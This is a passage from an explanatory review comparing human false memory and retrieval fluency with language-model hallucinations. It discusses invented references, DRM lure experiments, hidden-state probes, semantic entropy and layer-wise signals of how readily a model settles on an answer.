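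A model can therefore reject a name when asked to judge it, yet still base an answer on that name when asked something else. People may have a similar weakness, since the students in Hege and Dodson's study did not seem to check for missing details during recall.

A low rate of invention does not by itself show good monitoring. The models that most often declined questions about non-existent things also tended to decline more questions about common, real ones, so their low rate partly reflected a stricter standard for answering. Larger models did not always invent less. Among the Qwen 3 models, invented meanings for terms were least common at 14 billion parameters (8%) and rose again at 32 billion (14%). Jung and Gonen note that web search helps current chatbots because a search for an invented term often finds nothing, but the evidence that the term does not exist then comes from outside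 the model.

### Asking for the authors again

A name or title might feel familiar without bringing back any details, so asking for the details is a more demanding test. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) did this with book and article titles. They reason that a model that cites a real reference should also have information about its authors and contents, which is close to the expectation behind the distinctiveness heuristic.

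Researchers asked six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for each title. Of the 1,000 titles from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 47% did not exist, compared with 60% for ChatGPT. The researchers then asked each model who had written each of its own titles, three times in separate sessions so that it could not copy an earlier answer. The same model rated how much the lists of authors overlapped, and the researchers treated consistent lists as evidence that the reference was real.

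For comparison, they also asked ten times whether the reference existed and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. With GPT-4, the overlap between author lists separated real references from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.89 for the best version of the direct question. Asking for authors worked better than the direct question for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two methods gave the best results for every model, although neither was effective for the smallest Llama 2 model.

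The comparison between lists can miss an invented title that points to a likely author, because the model then names that author consistently. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it all three times to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. For an invented title on exploratory data analysis, it named John Tukey, who wrote a classic book on the subject, two times out of three. In the terms of the previous section, such titles raise $f$, the probability that a false memory includes the expected detail.

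The method can also reject a real reference if the model has learned the title but not the authors. This is more likely for an obscure paper than for a famous textbook, so inconsistent answers about authorship should count less against the obscure paper. The score doesn't adjust for how much the model should know about a particular reference. It only measures whether the answers agree, which is a general way to detect errors.

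The researchers also made the decision in this experiment. When they questioned GPT-4 repeatedly, its answers could provide evidence that a title was false, but it had already presented the title as an existing reference. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that changing how models generate answers could reduce such errors without new training. A system that ran these checks before replying would use the evidence, but it would need several extra queries for each reference.

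### Stopping when there is nothing left to recall

A model that recalls a set of memories also needs to stop at the right point, or it will omit true memories or invent false ones. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the diaries of fictional people. Each diary had one to eight entries, and each entry contained one to eight details, such as the time of day. The researchers trained models on the entries as separate documents, then asked for all of one person's entries in order.

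They also trained the models on the correct responses for 90% of the diarists. This taught the models the task but left them to work out the number of entries for the other 10%. An answer counted as correct only if it included every entry, added none, and got every detail right.

Small models stopped after a seemingly random number of entries. The eight diary lengths were equally common, so a random choice would be right one time in eight. Larger models stopped in the right place more often. In the OPT and Pythia families, this ability appeared with training data from 8,000 diarists. Flan-T5 models of every size still stopped at random with that much data, but the larger ones succeeded with data from 32,000 diarists. All of these models had at most about 3 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

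Long diaries were no harder than short ones, so the larger models were not simply accumulating errors. When Prato and colleagues put all of a person's entries into one training document, every model did much better, and all the Flan-T5 models reached nearly perfect accuracy. The models could evidently store and reproduce the text, but when it was spread across several documents, they often failed to collect it and stop at the right point.

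This is stronger evidence than a refusal would be that a model's behaviour can depend on how much it has stored. Recognising the diarist's name is not enough, because the model recognises people with one entry as well as people with eight. It is still unclear how the model stops. It might have learned the number of entries along with the name, or it might start to retrieve "Tom's Diary Entry 4" and stop because too little stored information supports it. Only the second process would resemble noticing a missing memory, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. Because the model was trained on correct responses, it is also hard to know whether a model would stop in time without such training.

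### Familiar names and missing details

Recognising a name is closer to familiarity than to the distinctiveness heuristic, because it doesn't involve comparing the details retrieved with the details expected.

The signals in Gemma also differ in timing from the human check. The known-name and unknown-name features appear at the name itself, before later attention extracts the requested fact, so they cannot reflect a failed search for it. The unknown-name feature instead seems to weaken the search, which makes it closer to a decision about whether to search than to a judgment about the result.

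The features could still carry some information about how much a model has stored about a name. Early layers add many attributes to a well-known name and may add fewer to an unknown one. Ferrando and colleagues could not separate this effect from simple familiarity, because the names about which a model can recall two facts usually also appear often in its training data.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a test of 36 models' knowledge of named subjects. A model gets credit only for a correct, specific fact that it could not have guessed from the name or the short description in the question. Researchers could use this test to find names that are common in the training text but for which a model can give almost no such facts. If the known-name feature were active for those names, it would be tracking familiarity rather than knowledge.

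Even a good measure of stored knowledge would miss some false recollections. For example, a model may wrongly give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago even though it has plenty of information about him, so the measure would not mark him as unknown. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and much less whether the result is true.

None of these studies shows a model comparing what it has retrieved with what it should have retrieved. Researchers could test for this by asking about two claims for which a model has equally little support, such as an Olympic medal for a famous senator and one for an obscure local councillor. A model making this comparison would reject the claim about the senator but answer "I don't know" about the councillor. To rule out the possibility that it just rated the first claim less plausible, researchers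 could alter its internal estimate of how well documented the person is and check whether the answer changes.

The closest existing tests use context memory. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) gives models a set of evidence that does not support the fact in question. They should answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact person, period and attribute, and "unknown" otherwise. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) keeps the scenario the same and changes only the rule for interpreting missing information. Some models answered "unknown" even when instructed to treat missing information as false. Both tests require a model to judge what an absence means, but the model is told how complete the record is, whereas a person wondering whether they ever shook hands with Richard Nixon has to estimate how complete their own memory is.

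## Errors built from real associations

When a model wrongly says that Obama was born in Chicago, the error is hard to recognise because his link with the city is real. The same association gives the model the right answer when someone asks where he began his political career. The closest equivalent in people is accepting a related lure, which means misremembering a word as part of a studied list because it is related to the words that were on it. Several groups have given models the word lists that produce this mistake in people.

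### Word lists that stay in view

Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, read 120 words from eight DRM lists and then judge whether each of 48 test words had been on them. The model recognised every studied word. It accepted 11.4% of the related lures and 5.3% of other unstudied words, whereas Roediger and McDermott's students had accepted 84% of the lures. Only eight test words were lures for lists the model had read, so it made about one such mistake per test. Two small downloadable models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, rejected every lure.

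In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six models twelve lists and then asked about 168 words one at a time. The table shows how often each model accepted a word as studied.

| Model | Related lures | Other unstudied words | Studied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0% | 99% |
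| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 32% | 33% | 98% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

People accept about 70% of the lures from the same lists. The larger model in each family made almost no errors. Qwen 2 7B accepted related and unrelated words equally often, which suggests that it generally tends to answer yes. Only Gemma 2 9B therefore showed a sizeable effect of association.

The lists were in context memory, where attention could compare "sleep" with each studied word and find no match. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without this exact access in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. Hybrid models keep two records of a text: attention stores a separate entry for every token, while a recurrent state compresses the whole text into a fixed number of values. After a model had read a list, the researchers deleted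 one of the records and asked whether a particular word had been on the list.

| Model | Lures accepted, attention record only | Lures accepted, compressed record only | Unrelated words accepted, compressed record only | Studied words accepted, compressed record only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0% | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1% | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| Falcon-H1 3B | 5% | 45% | 0% | 72% |
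| Falcon-H1 7B | 60% | 99% | 18% | 99% |

None of the four models accepted any lures when both records were intact. With only the compressed record, Qwen3.5 9B resembled a human participant. Its rates give a d′ of 3.80 for studied words against unrelated ones but only 0.25 against related lures, compared with 3.13 and 0.09 for Roediger and McDermott's students.

This is good evidence that exact access to the list protects models from the illusion, although not every model fit the pattern. Falcon-H1 7B also accepted many lures with only the attention record, but it accepted 56% of unrelated words in that condition as well. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 29% of lures with either record alone. Deleting a record also puts a model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, which could cause some of the errors.

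Similarity of meaning may be enough to produce the illusion once the exact words are gone. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) examines this in an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The lures from 24 DRM lists fell among the studied words, and a cut-off strict enough to exclude every unrelated word still let in 58% of the lures, close to the human rate.

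### Many facts about the same things

Afendulev and colleagues found that the compressed record also led to errors that recombined parts of words. After reading a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight", the smaller Qwen model accepted "sunlight" as a word from the list 32% of the time, compared with 18% or 5% when only one half of the word had appeared.

GPT-4.1 made a similar kind of error with the full text in view. Cao and colleagues gave it 980 invented facts, each placing an object in a location. They tested it on all of these and on 980 false pairs that recombined the same objects and locations, and ran the whole procedure five times with new names. They varied the fan, which is the number of studied facts that involve each object or location. As the fan rose from 1 to 20, false alarms rose from 16.9% to 52.5%, while hits stayed near the ceiling, at 97.0% and 98.8%. The corresponding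 values of d′ are:

$$d'_{1} = z(0.970) - z(0.169) \approx 1.881 + 0.958 \approx 2.84$$

$$d'_{20} = z(0.988) - z(0.525) \approx 2.257 - 0.063 \approx 2.19$$

The model was worse at telling true pairs from false ones at a fan of 20 than at a fan of 1, though sensitivity (d′) did not fall steadily in between. Hits rose slightly along with false alarms, so the model also became more biased toward accepting any pair.

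People show a similar increase. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, false alarms rose from 9% at a fan of 1 to 22% at a fan of 4, with no consistent fall in hits. False alarms may rise because overlapping facts make recall-to-reject harder. If an object has only one location, recalling it is enough to rule out any other, but if it has 20, the person or model has to check them all.

GPT-4.1's false alarms also rose as earlier questions and answers accumulated in the context, from 13% near the start of the test to 65% near the end. A model can therefore use the studied text inaccurately even when that text is still in view.

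### Sorting errors by what caused them

Errors of weight memory resemble human false recollection more closely, because the model cannot consult the original text. Cheang and colleagues studied these errors by having LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 statements about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They left out places because a city, a region and a country could all be correct answers, so the Obama example illustrates their idea but was not part of the test.

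They sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name. The model first completed the statement normally, which gave a probability for every possible next token. The researchers then blocked attention to the name and recorded the probabilities again. They measured the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

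Here $P(w)$ and $Q(w)$ are the probabilities of token $w$ before and after the blocking. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of predictions have no tokens in common. Suppose blocking attention to Obama's name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 10%. If we treat all other answers as one alternative, the divergence is about 0.40. If blocking attention to a little-known person's name lowered the probability of "Portland" only from 10% to 5%, the divergence would be less than 0.01.

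The researchers used the average divergence for correct answers as the cut-off. They classified wrong answers above it as associated hallucinations and those below it as unassociated.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16% of LLaMA's errors. They were more common for well-known people, making up about 29% of errors in the group with the most Wikipedia page views but only about 1% in the group with the fewest. A warning based on how obscure a subject is would therefore miss most of them.

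The masking test shows that an answer depends on the name, but not why. A model that knows nothing about a person could still guess the father's name from the surname, and blocking the surname would then change its answer a lot. But if such guesses were the main cause, associated hallucinations should also be common for obscure people, and they were rare. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, since some correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers. The two groups of errors probably overlap more than their names imply.

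### Similar hidden states

Geva and colleagues described a recall process in which the model first gathers information about the subject and then moves it to the last token. Cheang and colleagues found that correct answers and associated hallucinations were alike at both steps. The hidden states for the person's name were about equally large in both cases, while those for unassociated hallucinations were around 5% smaller in the middle layers. Attention also carried a similar amount of information from the name to the last token, but this was partly because the researchers had used attention to sort the errors. They therefore also disrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token directly, and again found similar effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations.

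When the model used a person's name, the last token's hidden state varied from person to person. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between these states (1 means two states point in the same direction) had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, but was still about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. The unassociated hallucinations formed a recognisable cluster, while the associated ones were scattered among the correct answers.

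One kind of error should therefore be harder to detect than the other. The researchers trained separate probes for each kind, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried simpler measures that need no access to hidden states. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
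|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Of the measures in this table, the probability of the model's answer is the closest to a person's confidence rating. It identified unassociated hallucinations well but did no better than guessing on associated ones. Similarly, the confidence ratings of Roediger and McDermott's students separated studied words from unrelated words far better than from related lures.

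A combined score can hide this weakness. If a detector scored 0.69 on associated hallucinations and 0.93 on the others, its score on LLaMA's natural mixture of errors would be 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, or about 0.89. *The Geometry of Truth* (Mir, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.96 for a detector that follows hidden states across layers, but it doesn't separate associated hallucinations from other errors, so we can tell little from that figure about how the detector handles the hardest cases.

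### Training a model to refuse

An outside detector can succeed even if the model doesn't use the signal, so Cheang and colleagues tried to teach the models to act on it. They trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations and 28% of those that had led to associated ones. But it also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so the 28% is no evidence that it could tell associated hallucinations from correct answers.

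When trained instead to refuse on associated hallucinations, the model refused only 33% of new examples. It presumably generalised poorly because these errors share no obvious pattern in its hidden states.

The evidence so far comes from natural errors, where researchers cannot control the strength of the associations. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes experiments that varied the strength of spurious correlations, which are patterns in the training data that help predict an answer but do not make it true. Stronger correlations made hallucinations harder to detect. They also made models recall fewer facts about known individuals and refuse fewer questions about unknown ones, even after training to say "I don't know". Increasing the models' size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. These results support the view that the associations themselves cause the difficulty,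 though the models are tiny by present standards.

Cheang and colleagues' models are also small, and they had to complete a sentence rather than answer freely. The researchers did not ask the models to state their confidence or test models that reason at length before answering. Such a model might recall several facts about Obama's family and work out that they point to Hawaii. The results therefore describe what a small model registers during a single attempt at recall, and may not apply to everything a current model can do.

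### Certain and wrong

A model can also be confidently wrong about a fact it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) had each model answer a question six times and counted the fact as known only if every answer was right. They then asked the question in a slightly different setting, such as a request from a child who needs help with a school project. When the model now answered wrongly, they measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and how closely repeated answers agreed in meaning.

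Even with each measure's cut-off set where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, between 10% and 40% of the errors were classed as certain.

*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), used a wider range of prompts. Llama 3.1 8B correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and "meticulously accurate". Models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of the questions whose answers they knew, depending on the model, the prompts and the set of questions. With ordinary-sounding prompts, they made 9% to 43% of their errors with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty.

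These confident errors recurred across prompts more than chance would predict. With Llama on one set of questions, the errors that were certain under one prompt overlapped by 26% with those that were certain under another, compared with 5% for random samples of errors of the same size. Chat training seemed to make errors more confident. About a fifth of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the original Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the chat version.

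Methods that withhold uncertain answers missed many of these errors, partly by definition, since the researchers selected the errors for their high certainty. More informatively, probes on hidden states performed almost as well on these high-certainty errors as on errors in general. Training the probes on more high-certainty errors improved the results further. Hidden states evidently contain some information about these errors that the model's certainty does not.

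### Truth or recall?

This result seems to conflict with the claim that hidden states mainly reflect recall, but the two studies tested different errors. Simhi and colleagues included only questions that the model could answer correctly. Cheang and colleagues did not require this, so many of their associated hallucinations may involve facts that the model never learned. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between errors that disappear when the question is reworded and errors that persist. The first kind might be easier for a probe to detect because the right answer is competing with the wrong one. The probe would then be detecting that competition, which is useful but not a general sign of truth.

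Another difference is that Simhi and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the answer, whereas Cheang and colleagues concentrated on the name and the point at which the model predicts the answer. This could matter because Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found that cues about truth reach hidden states by two routes. One depends on information passing from the question to the answer, and the other draws on the answer alone. They separated the routes by blocking attention and replacing tokens, and found that a model's internal states also differ depending on which route is involved.

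Luo and colleagues' work gives reason to doubt that hidden states reflect only recall, but it does not settle whether either route can expose a strong false association. "Chicago" names a real city with a real connection to Obama, so both the answer and its relation to the question could look sound.

Cheang and colleagues' results are consistent with a weak signal of truth. Their best probe on LLaMA scored 0.69 on associated hallucinations (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), clearly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the probe might have learned something else that goes along with errors. For example, if questions about spouses produced associated hallucinations more often than questions about fathers, a probe could score above 0.5 just by recognising the type of question.

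Some of the same information may also be available from the model's outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues that a good score for hidden states does not by itself show that they add anything, and that researchers should compare them with several output measures combined. For LLaMA's associated hallucinations, agreement between repeated answers alone reached 0.62, so the best probe might be only slightly better than a strong combination.

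Evidence from another method supports the idea that factual errors have more than one cause. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how strongly different parts of a model work together during true and false answers. On ordinary factual questions, errors coincided with poor coordination between the parts involved in recall. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the researchers attribute errors to too little monitoring of misleading premises and retrieved associations. "Monitoring" is their interpretation of these patterns, which do not establish that the model has a working check on its own memory.

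A stronger test would compare true and false answers to the same type of question about equally famous people, and would train the probe on some relations and test it on others. If the probe still identified associated hallucinations, it would more likely be detecting a general signal of truth than popularity, question type or strength of recall.

### Rejecting a strong association

People also have the most trouble rejecting false memories that fit what they have learned, but they can sometimes reject them by using recall-to-reject. In Gallo and colleagues' experiment, for example, the younger adults rejected some strong lures by remembering that they had seen them on the helper list.

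The equivalent for a model would be to recall "Honolulu" and reject "Chicago" because a person has only one birthplace. The model must know the correct fact to do this, so it could not help when an association fills a gap in the model's knowledge. It should be possible for the errors Simhi and colleagues studied, because the model had repeatedly answered the same question correctly.

Simhi and colleagues showed that changing a model's internal activity could recover some of this knowledge. They calculated the average difference in activity between correct and wrong answers, then added a multiple of it while the model was answering. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known facts, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on facts the model did not seem to know. Without the intervention, the models had not used what they knew to reject the wrong answers.

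## Ease of retrieval as a sign of truth

A person may doubt a wrong answer because it came to mind slowly, even if they remember nothing that would rule it out. Psychologists call the ease or speed of recall retrieval fluency. People treat fluency as a sign that a memory is real or a fact is true, and they are usually right to, because true memories tend to come to mind more easily than false ones.

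A language model passes each token through the same number of layers whether the sentence is about Paris or an obscure village, so it doesn't take longer to predict a word when the subject is obscure. Researchers therefore look for other signs of how easily the model chose an answer over the alternatives, such as the probability the model assigned to it.

### Mistaking ease for memory

The psychologist Edward Titchener described someone who glances across a street before crossing, looks away at a shop window, and then feels while crossing that they have crossed it before. In 1989 Jacoby and Whitehouse tried to produce the same illusion with words, as Balota (2026) recounts in *Attention, memory and consciousness*. Participants studied a list and then judged whether each word on a test had been on it. Just before each test word, the experimenters showed a prime, a word that was sometimes the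 test word itself. The prime stayed on screen for either half a second, long enough to read, or 50 milliseconds or less.

In Jacoby and Whitehouse's experiments, when the prime was too brief to read, people were more likely to say they had studied a test word if the prime matched it. When they could read the prime, a match made them less likely to say so. *Judgment heuristics and recognition memory* (Higham and Vokey, 2000) gives the false alarm rates after matching primes. In the first experiment, people accepted 36% of unstudied words after an unreadable prime and 24% after a readable one. In the second, the rates were 26% and 21%.

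Jacoby and Whitehouse explain these results by what people think made the test word easy to read. A matching prime makes the word easier to process. People who don't notice the prime conclude that they must have studied the word, while those who notice it attribute the ease to the prime and even overcorrect. The illusion seems to involve familiarity more than recollection. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* describes several recent experiments in which hidden primes mainly increased the number of words that people "just knew" were old, with less effect on the number they remembered studying.

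Higham and Vokey found that correctly naming a briefly flashed word could make students either more or less likely to say they had studied it. They flashed each test word, asked students to name it, and then showed it clearly and asked whether it had been on the study list. In the first experiment, the flashes lasted about 20 or 50 milliseconds. After the shorter flashes, students said studied words had been on the list 77% of the time if they had named them correctly and 66% if they had not. They had apparently taken naming a word correctly as a sign that they had studied it. In another experiment, the flashes lasted about 15 or 250 milliseconds, which made it obvious why some words were easier to name. There, naming a word correctly made students less likely to say it had been on the list.

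Ease of retrieval also affects judgments of fact. In 1993 Kelley and Lindsay showed people correct answers, related wrong answers and unrelated wrong answers before asking them general-knowledge questions. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, report that people were faster and more confident when they gave answers they had already seen, whether or not those answers were right. For example, someone who had just read "Sydney" might be quicker and more confident in naming it as the capital of Australia. The experimenters chose which answers people saw, so exposure must have caused the extra confidence, probably by making the answers easier to recall, though some people may also have taken them as hints.

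### Signs of effort in eyewitnesses

Gustafsson and colleagues tested whether signs of effort distinguish true from false memories of an event. They showed 56 people a film of an assault and interviewed them immediately afterwards and again two weeks later. They checked 5,918 statements against the film. The most useful signs of error were pauses longer than two seconds and hedges such as "I think" or "maybe". An index that combined the two averaged 0.77 for wrong statements and 0.42 for correct ones. Sounds such as "uh" were slightly more common in correct statements, perhaps because speakers also make them while planning a sentence.

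The difference in the index was 0.44 standard deviations. If the scores followed normal curves with equal spread, the AUROC would be

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.44}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.62$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal curve below a value. The same calculation for the witnesses' own confidence ratings, which differed by 0.70 standard deviations, gives about 0.69. These are rough conversions, especially for the index, since many statements contained no pauses or hedges at all. Differences in effort accounted statistically for 22.7% of the link between accuracy and confidence, so the witnesses probably relied on other cues as well.

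Other people can detect some of these signs. Gustafsson, Laukka and colleagues (2025), in *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, analysed recordings of 3,344 Swedish statements from the first round of interviews. Witnesses spoke faster, more loudly and with shorter pauses when they were right. The researchers played a selection of the statements to 277 people in Sweden, the United States and India. All three groups judged accuracy better than chance, even though the American and Indian listeners did not understand Swedish.

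Rehearsal can make confidence less trustworthy. In the 2022 study, half of the witnesses wrote down everything they remembered on four occasions between the two interviews. Their confidence in wrong statements rose by 6.5 points on a 100-point scale, while their confidence in right statements barely changed. Gustafsson and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two groups in how signs of effort changed over time, so the study does not establish that rehearsal raised confidence by making the errors easier to recall.

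### When the easy answer is wrong

Ease of retrieval is a useful guide to truth as long as the answers that come easily are mostly right. Koriat (2008) argues in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* that people are more confident in popular answers, and that their confidence tracks truth only because popular answers are usually correct.

Koriat asked people to match foreign words such as "chou" and "mei" with the English words "beautiful" and "ugly". People matched 58% of the pairs correctly, although they didn't know some of the languages at all. They also seemed to know when they were right, since their accuracy rose from 54% at the lowest confidence rating to 66% at the highest. In a later experiment, Koriat included many pairs that most people matched wrongly. For these pairs, people were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

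He found the same reversal with general-knowledge questions. People reached the popular answers faster, and the same person chose them more consistently on different occasions. Speed and consistency could therefore explain why people were more confident in popular answers, even false ones.

False memories can have the same advantage. After reading that an absentminded professor didn't have his car keys, people may remember reading that he forgot them. Koriat reports a recognition test by Brewer and Sampaio that included misleading sentences of this kind. People answered correctly on 71% of the ordinary sentences but only 31% of the misleading ones. Their average confidence on a seven-point scale was higher for right answers than for wrong ones on ordinary sentences (5.4 versus 4.8), but lower on misleading sentences (5.0 versus 5.8).

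Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes that a question brings a sample of considerations to mind. People's confidence depends on how consistently those considerations support the chosen answer, and is in effect an estimate of whether a new sample would lead to the same choice. Researchers can measure something very similar in a language model by asking it the same question repeatedly and comparing its answers.

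### Probability and entropy

The simplest candidate in a model is the probability of the answer itself. If an answer $y$ to a question $x$ consists of $n$ tokens, its probability is the product

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. An answer with three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a total probability of about 0.65, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to a probability gives about 0.87 per token.

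This measure catches many errors, but Cheang and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing on associated hallucinations.

The probability of one answer gives no information about its rivals. Entropy takes them into account by measuring how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens $w$:

$$H = -\sum_w P(w)\ln P(w)$$

Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.5. The entropy is about 0.69 if "Honolulu" has the other 0.5, but about 2.65 if fifty other cities have 0.01 each. A person might similarly hesitate between two names or have only a vague idea of the answer, and each situation calls for a different next search.

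Both measures also mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. A model might split its probability between "Honolulu" and "He was born in Honolulu", which would make the answer look doubtful even though both replies name the same place.

A response's probability can also rise for reasons unrelated to truth, as fluency can in people. The background sentences that Srinivas and colleagues gave the Pythia models made some responses more likely without giving the models better evidence for them. The answers that Kelley and Lindsay showed people in advance had a similar effect.

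### Agreement among repeated answers

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, deals with the problem of wording by comparing the meanings of whole answers. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times in separate sessions. The model picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the answers can differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
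3. Calculate the share $p_i$ of the answers in each group $i$, and then the entropy of those shares:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

In another version, answers count in proportion to the probabilities that the model gave them.

Suppose a model answers a question about Obama's birthplace ten times. Six answers mean Honolulu, three mean Chicago and one means Jakarta. The semantic entropy is

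$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The table compares this with other possible results.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honolulu 10 | 0 | Right |
| Chicago 10 | 0 | Wrong |
| Chicago 9, Honolulu 1 | 0.33 | Wrong |
| Honolulu 6, Chicago 3, Jakarta 1 | 0.90 | Right |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 | None |

A detector that treats low entropy as a sign of truth would rank the model that outputs "Chicago" nine times above the one that outputs "Honolulu" six times. Koriat found the same reversal with questions that most people answer wrongly. More samples would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model makes the error.

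The grouping rule also affects the score. "Honolulu" implies "Hawaii", but "Hawaii" does not imply "Honolulu", so a strict test puts them in different groups. If two of the six correct answers had been "Hawaii", the entropy would have risen from 0.90 to 1.28, and the model would have seemed less certain only because its correct answers differed in precision.

Agreement between repeated answers was somewhat better than guessing at detecting Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations, which suggests that the model gave different answers for at least some of these errors when asked again. Asking repeatedly for a related detail, as Agrawal and colleagues did when they asked who wrote a reference, can also expose some errors that the model repeats consistently.

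Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometry of Divergence* that researchers can instead approximate semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. The hidden states from one attempt therefore already contain some information about how much a model's answers would vary.

### The layer at which an answer settles

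Researchers can also look at how early in the stack of layers the final answer takes the lead. They translate the hidden state after each layer into scores for possible next words, much as Geva and colleagues did to find out what information a subject's name carried. The layer at which the answer settles is the first one from which the final answer stays in first place:

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : \hat{y}^{(k)} = \hat{y}^{(L)} \text{ for every } k \geq \ell\}$$

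Here $\hat{y}^{(k)}$ is the highest-scoring word after layer $k$, and $L$ is the last layer. In a model with 32 layers, an answer that scores highest from layer 18 onward settles earlier than one that moves into first place at layer 30. Of the measures taken within a single step, this is the closest to speed of recall, although the model runs all 32 layers in both cases.

An early lead is not necessarily a sign of knowledge, because a common word might take it just by often following similar sentences, as "Pickleball" may have done in the sentence about Michael Batkin. Models also do not all recall facts in the same way, so the layer number means different things in different models. A cut-off chosen for one model or type of question may therefore not suit another.

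Recent detectors use more than the settling layer. Liang and colleagues describe a 2025 probe that detects hallucinations by tracking how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. Mir's detector does the same, but its overall score does not show how much the settling layer contributed.

The settling layer may well miss many associated hallucinations. If "Chicago" and "Honolulu" reach the last token by the same route, as Cheang and colleagues' results suggest, they could well settle at similar layers.

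### How long the model takes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can use more tokens on one question than on another. The length of the reasoning might therefore be a sign of difficulty, like a witness's pauses. But long reasoning on a hard question may also come from careful checking, so length is useful only if it separates right from wrong answers among questions of similar difficulty.

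Liang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from agents, models that take a series of actions to complete a task. They tested three models on maths and coding problems that users explained in stages, and on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Failed attempts were consistently longer than successful ones because they had more retries, stalls and back-and-forth exchanges. The study measured the length of whole conversations, and the tasks required much more than recall, so it only weakly supports using reasoning length to detect false recollections.

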